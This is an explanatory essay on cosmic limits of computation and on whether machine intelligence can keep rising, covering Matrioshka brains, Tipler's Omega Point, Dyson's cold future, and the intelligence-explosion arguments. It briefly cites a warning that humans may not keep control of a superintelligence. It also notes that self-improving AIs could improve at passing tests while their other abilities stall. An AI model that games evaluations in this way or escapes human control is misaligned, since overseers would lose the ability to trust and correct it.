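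The plan depends on self-copying machines, because without them the first square kilometre of solar panels could not expand. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mine on Mercury today, at great cost, and they treat dismantling the planet as a fully automated version of that mine. They note that NASA had a design for a self-copying lunar factory in 1980. They give the machine that lands in the new galaxy a weight of 30 grams, partly because an acorn can weigh one gram and still grow into an oak. But an acorn needs soil, water and air, and it makes only oaks, while the machine would have to restart on a bare asteroid after billions of years and build an industry.

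The six hours in the title depend on the machine weighing only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-tonne machine, based on a detailed design from 1980. Powering the launches would then take between 750 and 11,400 years. They note that this is still short by cosmic standards, but it is a much bigger commitment than six hours.

They also acknowledge two weak points, the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust. The number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, a probe bound for the most distant galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light would need hundreds of trillions of spares instead of 40.

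### Would it be one mind?

If somebody built a computer around a star, signals between its distant parts would be delayed, because no signal can travel faster than light. The faster the computer thought, the longer these delays would be compared with the time each thought took.

| Size of machine | Time for light to cross it | How long this feels to a mind a million times faster than ours |
|---|---|---|
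| Earth | 43 milliseconds | 12 hours |
| Jupiter | Half a second | 5 days |
| Shell at Earth's distance from the Sun | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| The galaxy | 100,000 years | 100 billion years |

Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time a component takes to do one step. The two are about equal in the human brain, where a nerve signal takes roughly a millisecond to cross and a neuron takes about as long to fire. In the internet of 1999, the crossing time was about 3 times the step time. In a shell of computers at Earth's distance from the Sun, with components that take a trillionth of a second per step, it would be nearly 10^15 times the step time.

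The brain as a whole takes a few tenths of a second to act. Sandberg estimates from this that a mind like ours, running at our speed, could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. If it ran a million times faster, it would have to fit into about 30 metres. A mind that fast would therefore have to be about the size of a large building, far smaller than a star, to stay as unified as a person.

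The time signals take to cross a star-sized system is a good reason to think of it as a civilisation rather than a single mind. If an AI on one side of the shell asked a question of an AI on the other, and both thought a million times faster than we do, the first would experience more than 60 years before the answer arrived. By then it might have forgotten why it asked, and both would have learned things and changed their plans. Bradbury accepted that a larger Matrioshka brain would think more slowly, and said that increasing its size had diminishing returns.

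Sandberg replies that a slow mind can still be one mind. Our brains contain fast systems that handle most perception and movement, and a slower conscious level that steps in when needed. We consciously take credit for what the fast systems did a few hundred milliseconds earlier, without noticing the delay. A larger mind could have many more levels, with the highest ones thinking very slowly. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* he adds that such a system as a whole might find that the universe moves at a convenient speed, even if its members found the universe frozen.

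A mind this large would think very slowly. Human reaction time is roughly three times as long as the slowest signals take to cross the brain. If one thought similarly takes three times as long as light needs to cross the system, the shell around the Sun would have a thought every 50 minutes, and a mind the size of the galaxy would have one every 300,000 years. A galaxy-sized mind as old as the Milky Way would have had fewer than 50,000 thoughts by now, about as many as a person has in four hours.

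Sandberg is right that slowness alone doesn't divide a mind. If everything in your brain ran at half speed, you would still be one person. But his comparison overlooks that a neuron can't do much on its own while it waits for the rest of the brain, whereas a part of the shell could be a complete mind with decades to itself between messages. It could form its own opinions about whether to go along with the whole. The builders could prevent this by making the parts too simple to have opinions, but then the fast parts would do no thinking of their own.

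Sandberg also points out that people still feel unified after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain. This is weaker support than it looks, because Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize for studying such patients, concluded that each half had a mind of its own.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, probes travel directly to distant galaxies, so only one or two rounds of copying separate any colony from home. They expect this to leave little room for the colonies' goals to drift apart, so four billion galaxies might all carry out the same plan. But the colonies could not form a single mind, even a slow one, because cosmic expansion would eventually cut them off from one another permanently. Unless something can travel faster than light, a universe that woke up as Kurzweil describes would contain many separate minds.

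This hardly matters for the comparative sense of "god-like", because a civilisation of minds that each thought a million times faster than we do would be as hard for us to match as a single mind.

### A first step of 100 billion watts

On 30 January 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's aim of keeping up with "the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI". The application also calls the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). This notice, dated 4 February, invited public comment but did not approve the application.

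The satellites would orbit between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up and pass data to each other by laser. They would number about 59 times the 16,910 satellites that Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) lists as in orbit at the time. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its launch deadlines and the bond it normally requires from operators. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Files Federal Request To Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites* reports a widespread belief that the million is an opening bid and that regulators will approve far fewer. It also raises the problem of cooling. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and at room temperature a flat panel sheds at most about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides. Each 100 kilowatts of computing would therefore need at least 110 square metres of radiator.

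The FCC's notice gives no figure for power. If each of the million satellites used 100 kilowatts, the system would use 100 billion watts, about a tenth of the terawatt that Musk and Patel discussed. That would power an enormous amount of computing by present standards, but the Sun gives out nearly four quadrillion times as much power. Adding the satellites' power to the 18 trillion watts that people used in 2013 would move humanity from 0.7255 to 0.7258 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale.

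Closing the rest of the gap would take about 52 doublings, most of which could not happen near the Earth. Satellites covering the whole sky at an altitude of 2,000 kilometres would catch less than a billionth of the Sun's light. To collect more, SpaceX or its successors would have to put collectors around the Sun and get the material from somewhere like Mercury. That would require Armstrong and Sandberg's self-copying factories, which nobody has built.

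## Proposals for endless computation

Even a civilisation that collected the light of every star it could reach would eventually run out of energy, because the longest-lived stars burn out and cool within about 10^14 years and other fuel is limited too. Two physicists nevertheless argued that thinking could go on without limit. The proposal by Frank Tipler, of Tulane University, requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses, while Dyson's requires one that expands for ever and keeps getting colder. In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion is speeding up, which counts against both proposals.

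### Tipler's Omega Point

The name comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. He thought evolution had produced first life and then a layer of thought around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. People can't spread out for ever on a finite planet, so he expected their minds to draw together into a single higher being, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. He asked readers to treat his book *The Phenomenon of Man* "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", but it contains nothing astronomers could measure.

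Tipler borrowed the name in the 1980s and added physics, most fully in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). In his version, life spreads through the whole universe and then steers its collapse. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes Deutsch's summary of the theory, in which a universe "finite in both space and time" still has unlimited memory, energy and computational steps.

It is logically possible for a computer to perform infinitely many steps in a finite time if it doubles its speed each time the remaining time halves. For example, it could perform a trillion steps in the first half of the remaining time, another trillion in half of what is then left, and so on. Each period contains the same number of steps and there is always another period, so the total has no limit.

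Computation also needs more and more energy, because the Landauer limit rises with temperature and a collapsing universe gets hotter. Tipler answered that the collapse would be uneven. If space shrinks faster in one direction than in another, radiation arriving from the first direction is hotter, and an engine can run on the temperature difference, as a steam engine runs on the difference between its boiler and the air. This difference grows without limit as the end of the collapse approaches.

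The parts of the computer must also keep communicating. In an ordinary collapse, light from distant regions doesn't have time to arrive before the end, so the universe splits into parts that can never communicate again. Tipler and four colleagues described an exception in *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*. In their model, light circles the universe infinitely many times before the end, and every history finishes at the same point. To get this result, they had to add a substance with negative pressure. The later in the collapse the substance appears, the more of it the model requires, without limit.

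Tipler's best-known claim was that computers in this final era would resurrect the dead by simulating them. Bekenstein's formula limits the information in a 70-kilogram person inside a sphere one metre in radius to at most about 2 × 10^45 bits. The number of possible people is therefore finite, though extremely large, and a computer with unlimited steps could simulate them all without any record of who had lived. But the simulation would also include everyone who might have lived. Your grandmother would appear alongside countless near-copies with slightly different memories, and nobody could tell which one was right. Philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect copy would be her.

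Tipler identified the Omega Point with God, but his computers would not be all-knowing. At any moment before the end, they would have completed only finitely many steps. Suppose they ran the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and no exception exists. Unless they found a proof, the program would still be running at every moment they existed, and there would be no later moment at which they could conclude that the conjecture is true. So the Omega Point could be god-like in the physical-limit sense, if our universe allowed it, but not in the absolute sense.

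### Tipler's predictions

Unusually, Tipler listed predictions that physicists could test. One concerned the Higgs boson, a particle nobody had yet detected. Physicists give its mass in GeV, a unit of energy.

| Tipler's prediction | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| Space is closed, like the surface of a sphere, so the universe is finite | Space is flat as far as anyone can measure, though it could be a very large closed space |
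| The expansion will stop and reverse | The expansion is speeding up, as two teams reported in 1998 |
| The Higgs boson has a mass of about 220 GeV, give or take 20 | Its mass is about 125 GeV, according to experiments at CERN since 2012 |
| Life will spread everywhere and steer the collapse | Nobody can test this yet |

The accelerating expansion of the universe is the most serious problem, because the Omega Point can't exist unless the universe collapses. The mass of the Higgs boson matters less, since a universe might collapse whatever that mass is. A closed universe would have to collapse if it contained only ordinary matter and radiation, but physicists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which can keep even a closed universe expanding for ever.

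The theory had harsh critics before 1998. In a 1994 review in *Nature*, the cosmologist George Ellis called Tipler's book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". The label fits the theology better than the cosmology, which made testable predictions of the kind pseudoscientists usually avoid. Deutsch made a similar distinction in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), defending the physics but rejecting the theological conclusions. He thought Tipler's exaggerated claims had put other scientists off the whole theory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he regarded the theory as refuted by observation.

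Tipler kept the theory and changed the argument for it. Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, starts from unitarity, the principle in quantum mechanics that information is never destroyed. He then reasons as follows:

1. Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole slowly evaporates and destroys the information inside it. Information is never destroyed, so the universe must end before any black hole has finished evaporating.
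2. The universe must therefore collapse, which means that the acceleration must eventually stop.
3. As the universe shrinks, Bekenstein's bound on entropy would fall below the entropy the universe already contains, unless all its parts stay in contact until the end.
4. A collapse in which all the parts stay in contact is infinitely unlikely to happen by chance, so intelligent life must steer it.

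The first step is weak, because the information may escape as the black hole evaporates. Most physicists now expect this, and Hawking accepted it in 2004. In that case unitarity doesn't require the universe to end. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, counts it as an advantage that his solution needs no new physical laws. But it does need life to bring about an outcome that he agrees would otherwise be infinitely improbable. If a theory implied such an outcome, most of us would recheck the theory rather than conclude that someone must be bringing it about.

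The revision also made the theory much harder to test. Tipler's 1994 version predicted that the universe would collapse and that the Higgs boson would have a particular mass, and within 20 years observers had evidence against both. The later version predicts that the expansion will one day stop accelerating, which no observation of the present expansion could refute. A precise vision of the cosmic future can be proved wrong, which is a reason to prefer it to one like Teilhard's, but it loses this advantage if its author can postpone the crucial event whenever the evidence is unfavourable.

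### Dyson's cold future

The problem in an expanding universe is cold rather than heat, and Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, saw the cold as an opportunity. He assumed that consciousness depends on how matter is arranged, not on what kind of matter it is, so minds could move from flesh into something better suited to the cold. He also assumed a scaling rule, under which a copy of a living thing with all its energies halved, in surroundings at half the temperature, would feel exactly the same but live half as fast.

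A mind at half the temperature would then use a quarter of the power, because it would have half as many thoughts per second and each thought would take half as much energy. Dyson measured its life in "subjective time", which in effect counts its thoughts. If the mind keeps getting colder, each thought takes less energy than the one before, so an infinite number of thoughts could use a finite total amount of energy, just as the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

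But the mind must also shed its waste heat. Dyson showed that the power a given number of electrons can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, while the heat the mind produces falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature, the mind would produce heat faster than it could lose it. For a civilisation like ours, using all the electrons in Earth's biosphere as its radiator, the minimum temperature is about 10^-21 kelvin. Life that can cool no further uses power at a constant rate, so it would eventually exhaust any finite supply of energy.

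Dyson's solution was hibernation. The civilisation thinks for part of the time but radiates heat all the time. If it spends a smaller fraction of its time awake as it cools, its average heat production also falls with the cube of the temperature, and the radiator can keep up. In his example, both the temperature and the fraction of time awake fall in proportion to t^(-3/8), where t is the age of the universe:

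thoughts so far ∝ t^(1/4)

average power ∝ t^(-9/8)

The civilisation's subjective time grows without limit, while its power use falls fast enough for the total energy used over all future time to be finite. Each time the universe becomes 16 times older, the civilisation's subjective time doubles and it uses about 29 per cent of its remaining energy. When the universe is a million times its present age, the civilisation will have a temperature of about 1.7 kelvin. It will be awake for the equivalent of eight minutes a day and, while awake, will think 178 times more slowly than we do.

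Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the human species could live for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives out in eight hours, and that a galaxy's energy could support a society 10^24 times more complex.

An immortal mind also needs a growing memory, because a machine with a fixed number of possible states must eventually repeat itself. Dyson noted that a digital memory made from a finite number of atoms has a maximum size. He suggested storing information in quantities that vary continuously, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, astronomers can measure the angle to more digits, so the memory's capacity grows, but only with the logarithm of time. If the universe must become ten times older for each extra digit, an immortal civilisation can keep very little of what it learns. Distant civilisations could also exchange unlimited messages using finite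 energy. In an interview, Dyson explained that transmission would keep slowing, but that they would have time to wait.

He also considered a collapsing universe and found no way for life there to have an unlimited number of thoughts. Under his scaling rule, life speeds up as its surroundings get hotter. But each time the remaining time halves, the temperature of the background radiation rises by a factor of only about 1.6. Each period would therefore contain about 79 per cent as many thoughts as the one before, and the total would be less than five times the number in the first. Even this finite total would take unlimited energy, because each thought would use more energy than the last. In Tipler's proposal, by contrast, an uneven collapse supplies unlimited energy, so life doesn't have to keep to the background temperature.

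Dyson admitted he had no idea what could replace nerves, muscles or a brain at such low temperatures. His calculation shows only that endless thought does not obviously conflict with the physical laws he used.

### Objections from an accelerating universe

After the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, Krauss and Starkman, physicists at Case Western Reserve University, argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that Dyson's plan would fail. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, meaning that its density never changes, then events beyond a certain distance can never affect an observer. The paper puts this horizon at about 18 billion light years. In about two trillion years, everything outside our supercluster of galaxies would be undetectable.

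The horizon also gives off very faint radiation at a constant temperature of roughly 10^-30 kelvin. Nothing can stay colder than this without a refrigerator, which uses energy. Dyson's plan requires the temperature to fall forever, so it fails once life reaches this minimum. Each thought then requires at least a certain amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only finitely many thoughts.

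Krauss and Starkman also raised objections that apply even without acceleration. One is that hibernating life needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and can't work at arbitrarily low temperatures. Any clock made of finitely many particles will also break down eventually, and nobody will be awake to repair it. Another objection is that each atom of the radiator will only ever interact with a finite number of particles of background radiation. After some point it will probably never meet another, so the civilisation will lose thermal contact with its surroundings.

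Krauss and Starkman's most general objection to endless computation comes from quantum mechanics. A finite object can have only certain energies. Each time it erases information or loses heat, it has to move to a lower one, so doing this for ever would require infinitely many energies, which no finite object has. The object could avoid erasing anything by computing reversibly, but with a finite memory it would only rearrange the same information for ever, and they don't count this as life.

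Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted his critics' conclusion that life cannot last for ever, but only for digital life, which stores information in separate states, and not for analog life, which uses continuous quantities. His example was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud cools, it expands, and each grain has more possible states. If the cloud becomes four times as wide, each grain has eight times as many. The cloud never gets stuck at a lowest energy level, because the levels become more numerous and closer together. If Dyson is right, an AI would have to be analog to live for ever.

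This is a good answer to the staircase argument, but it doesn't help if dark energy is constant. The cloud could not cool below the temperature of the horizon, and it could not remain a single system if it grew wider than the horizon. According to *The Beginning and the End*, Dyson himself later wrote that his plan fails if the acceleration continues.

In 2004 Krauss and Starkman calculated how much computing an accelerating universe allows. *Universal Limits on Computation* imagines a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines in every direction at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. They can usefully go only half as far as the horizon, because energy sent from any farther away would never arrive. The expansion also weakens the beams on the way. Altogether, only about 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon gets home, or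 about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Dividing this by the minimum energy for processing one bit at the horizon's temperature gives the limit:

bits processed in all future time ≤ 1.35 × 10^120

Letting the machines compute where they are and send home only the answers would yield about a sixth as much computation as beaming the energy home. It avoids the loss from weakened beams, but each machine has only a limited time before it loses contact with home. Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would double 400 times in that period and grow by a factor larger than the limit on total computation.

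Reversible computers could get past this limit, but with finite memories they still could not have new thoughts for ever.

A finite future could still be extremely long. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the available energy could support creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10^50 years, if matter lasts that long.

### If dark energy changes

These proposals depend on how dark energy behaves in the future. In March 2025, researchers using the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that it is weakening. When they combined their map with measurements of exploding stars and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, a changing dark energy fitted the data better than a constant one. The significance was between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue of exploding stars, which is below the 5 sigma physicists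 usually want before they claim a discovery. Later that year, another team made the much more controversial claim that the universe's expansion is already slowing down.

If dark energy keeps weakening towards zero, the limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits no longer holds, because the horizon gets larger and colder. In the simplest cases, the horizon's temperature falls in proportion to 1/t. Dyson's civilisation cools more slowly, in proportion to t^(-3/8), so it would never reach the minimum temperature set by the horizon. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* revisited Dyson's question for this kind of dark energy and found cases in which life could continue indefinitely.

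Krauss and Starkman's other objections would remain. They had already considered dark energy that fades, and argued that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy in any universe that expands for ever. Matter keeps spreading out, and gravity can pull it in only from a limited region. Even a black hole that swallowed all the radiation it met would need to start with about 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe to collect infinite energy. Dyson could accept this limit because he needed only a finite supply, but his proposal would still require a reliable alarm clock.

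Dark energy could also get stronger, which would shrink and warm the horizon and greatly lower the limit on computation. A civilisation would do best to compute as early as possible, before the temperature rose. In one case that Krauss and Starkman considered, machines computing in place could do up to 10 billion times as much computation as a central computer.

A third possibility is that dark energy becomes negative and pulls the universe back together. DESI's measurements don't show that this will happen, because they describe the past, and models with very different futures can fit the same history. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes "a confusing number of mutually exclusive models", in most of which life eventually ends. A collapse would give Tipler the ending he needs, but his prediction for the Higgs boson would still be wrong. Somebody would also have to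 steer the universe into a state that it would almost certainly never reach by itself.

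## Can machine intelligence keep rising?

Nobody knows how to write a program far more intelligent than its programmers. But according to an argument from the 1960s, people need only build a machine that is better than they are at building machines, and machines will then build the more intelligent ones.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published the argument in 1965. It concerns an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

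1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good compares the machine with one person at a time, but it takes a large team to design a computer. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still be worse than the thousands of people who built it together. If it does beat the whole team, it can design a better machine than they could, and so presumably a better one than itself, but Good's argument doesn't establish how much better. If the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the improvements never stop, yet no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar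 objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the work has to wait for something that AI can't speed up.

Chalmers gave a more careful version in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" to mean one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

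1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Chalmers qualifies each premise by saying that it holds unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. He supports the first premise by arguing that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence, and that people could in principle copy a brain or repeat what evolution did.

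The second premise depends on how people achieve AI. If they write or train a program, they can probably keep improving it, and a few decades of improvement should take it past human intelligence. Some methods don't lead to continued improvement. People have long produced human-level intelligence by having children, for example, without learning how to produce anything greater. Engineers who copied a brain might also not know how to make a more intelligent one.

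Chalmers's defence of the third premise relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine could always design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, 25 generations would multiply intelligence by more than ten. Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail, but he notes that only one ability, such as skill at designing AI, has to grow by being used to improve the ability itself, as long as the other abilities we care about rise with it.

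### Can anything be a thousand times smarter?

"Ten per cent more intelligent" makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denied that it is in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that different minds are good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" doesn't mean anything.

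That goes too far, because a machine that did better than every human on every dimension would be more intelligent than us however we weighed the dimensions. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires nearly this. Kelly's point is more damaging to the proportionality thesis, because we can know that one machine beats another at everything without knowing whether it is 10 per cent better or twice as good.

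It also damages a claim that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made in November 2026. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that it is hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The problem is the number, since "in every field" makes sense for the reason just given.

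In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses chess to show why. Players usually measure skill by Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. A player with three times the strength of an opponent has three-to-one odds of beating them. Someone with 1,000 times the strength of a club player rated 1,500 would have a rating of 2,700, which is only 1.8 times as high. A few dozen living grandmasters play at that level. So a machine "1,000 times better" than the club player might be no better than the best humans, or it might need a rating of 1.5 million, depending on whether we measure by strength or by Elo rating.

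Other fields have the same problem. If a doctor diagnoses 95 patients in 100 correctly, no machine can be right 1,000 times as often. It could make a thousandth as many mistakes, or one in every 20,000 patients. It could also diagnose 1,000 patients in the time the doctor takes to diagnose one, without being any more accurate. Wang may have just meant "much smarter", and his worry about control would still apply. But he also wrote that machines now lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" rather than intelligence. If he is right, making them a thousand times more intelligent would not by itself supply those things.

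### The best possible learner

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale for all minds. Their idea was to give an agent every task that a computer could set, score its performance on each from 0 to 1, and add up the scores, counting simple tasks for more than complicated ones:

intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(-K) × (expected score on the task)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so a task that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

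Hutter had already described the agent that does best on this scale, which he called AIXI. It treats every possible program as a theory of the world it is in. At each moment it does the following:

- It rejects every program that conflicts with what it has observed so far.
- It gives each remaining program a probability that halves with every extra bit of length.
- It works out how much reward each course of action would bring if each program were true, and averages these rewards using the probabilities.
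- It takes the first action of the best course, observes what happens and starts again.

Suppose AIXI has seen the digits 0101010101. One program prints 01 forever, while another prints 01 five times and then only ones. If the second program is 20 bits longer, AIXI assigns it a probability about a million times lower, so it predicts a 0 next. If a 1 appears instead, AIXI rejects the first program and continues with those that still fit the data. AIXI also needs no separate rule for when to explore. It tries something new only when the information is likely to bring enough reward later.

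No other agent can score higher than AIXI, so it is an upper bound on intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. It still doesn't know everything, because it starts with no experience and has to learn. It is also best only on average. If the task is to open a safe with a 20-digit code, a much stupider agent that happens to have the code built in will beat it.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to determine what every program will output next. Some programs run for ever without any further output, and by Turing's argument no program can identify all of these. A machine that followed AIXI's method would wait for them indefinitely. It could avoid this by ignoring programs above a certain length and stopping slow ones, but each extra bit of length would double the number of programs to run. A 400-bit program is only as long as about 50 letters of text, but on Lloyd's estimate there are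 more programs of that length than there have been operations in the history of the universe.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, nevertheless think that AIXI helps us understand real machines. The group is mostly from Google DeepMind and includes Hutter and Legg. They suggest that training a large model to predict text is a rough, practical version of what AIXI does when it looks for short programs that explain its observations, and that adding planning would bring the model closer to AIXI as a whole. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. The definition also has a weakness, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can change how real machines rank.

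### How high is the ceiling?

Each score on Legg and Hutter's scale is at most 1, so the total can't rise for ever. Whether machines could greatly surpass us depends on how far below the maximum we are. Walsh compares such a limit to the speed of light and sees no evidence either way. It would be a strange coincidence, though, if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum, since human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on 20 watts, restrictions that don't apply to a data centre.

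Ord lists six places where the rise might stop:

- **The limits of intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, would lose a game that was unfairly stacked against it, and could not predict some chaotic events.
- **The limits of the available resources.** The best possible program would still have only one star's energy until it spread further, which would be slow.
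- **The limits of a kind of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The limits of a kind of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best program that the same hardware could run.
- **The limits of the training data.** Nobody has written down everything a skilled nurse knows, so a model may have no way to learn it from text.
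- **Earlier limits.** The AI that starts the process may have weaknesses that stop it sooner.

Ord's list shows that an intelligence explosion might not reach the first of these limits, though people who discuss explosions often assume that one would and so imagine the result as perfectly rational or even all-knowing. For example, an explosion could multiply the abilities of neural networks many times over and then stop at the best possible neural network, which might be god-like in the comparative sense but far below the physical limit. Explosions that began from different designs could also end at different levels.

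### Do the returns diminish?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that growth in machine intelligence would slow well before it reached anything like AI++. He thinks the claim that this growth will accelerate for a long time is so strong that it needs strong evidence, and that what we know about research is evidence against it.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Another reason is that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If half the time in a research project is spent writing code and half running experiments, a machine that wrote code instantly would only double the project's speed. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing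 power has brought only linear improvement at tasks such as chess.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because it relies on Elo ratings, and, as Ord points out, steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. The evidence about ideas doesn't depend on a choice of scale in the same way, since anyone can count researchers and transistors.

Chalmers thinks returns might increase instead. The gap in ability between Turing and an average person was small compared with the gap between people and mice, yet it was enough for Turing to invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important. But Turing lived when the computer was ready to be invented. Equally brilliant people who came later have had to share smaller discoveries.

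Genewein and colleagues respond to the 18-fold increase in human researchers by arguing that AI would make researchers cheap. They estimate that each year chips provide 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on chips grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing a given task needs to a third. Together, these make "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months, while the same increase in human researchers took decades.

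This reply is good if research is limited by thinking, but new researchers also need to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than on the final training of its models. A million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips. The tenfold growth rate also includes gains from better algorithms, which come from the research that may be getting harder.

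### Four routes past human level

Most of *From AGI to ASI* concerns how machines might get from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. By its standard, a superintelligent system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must work perhaps ten times faster.

| Route | How it would work | Main doubt |
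|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Companies train larger models on more data, and run many more copies | Money, power or useful data may run out |
| New methods | Researchers find a better way to build AI than today's neural networks | Nobody can forecast a discovery |
| Groups of AIs | Many AGIs divide up the work, as people do in a company | Identical copies may gain little from working together |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI improves the code, data or teamwork behind the next AI | The process may soon fizzle out |

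The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can help another. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Walsh's favourite comparison is a reason for some caution, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. If every copy lacked an idea the problem required, more copies might not help.

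Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier". They consider a modern model trained on as much text as today's models get, but with no science later than the early seventeenth century. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. People developed those concepts over centuries by observing the world and testing their guesses. An AI that had to do the same could think of hypotheses quickly but would still have to wait for experimental results, because faster thinking doesn't make cells grow or chemicals react any faster.

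Another difficulty for recursive self-improvement is knowing whether each new system is better than the last. In Go the rules determine who won, so a program can play itself millions of times and keep whatever works. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable test of general intelligence, least of all for systems cleverer than the people who write the test. Without one, a series of AIs could get better at passing tests while their other abilities stayed the same or declined.

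### When growth reaches infinity and when it doesn't

If machines do improve themselves, how fast could their abilities grow? Economists often model this with an equation in which A stands for capability:

rate of growth of A = k × A^r

The number k sets the overall speed, and r measures the returns. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of growth, and A grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, A passes every finite level before a fixed date, which Ord calls singular growth. Suppose r is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1, with time in years. A reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and by the end of the year it would be infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year.

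Ord shows that this sharp division between exponential and singular growth comes from the choice of equation. Suppose instead that the rate of growth is A × log A. This increases faster than A itself, so growth is faster than any exponential. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one year, 24 million after two, and a number with 21 digits after three. But it never becomes infinite. The tenth doubling takes roughly a tenth of a year and the hundredth roughly a hundredth, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no limit. For any rule f that gives the rate of growth at each level of A, the general test is whether the following total is finite:

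time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)

Total progress could plausibly follow the rule A × log A, for example if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows. Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word "singularity", preferred this rule because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

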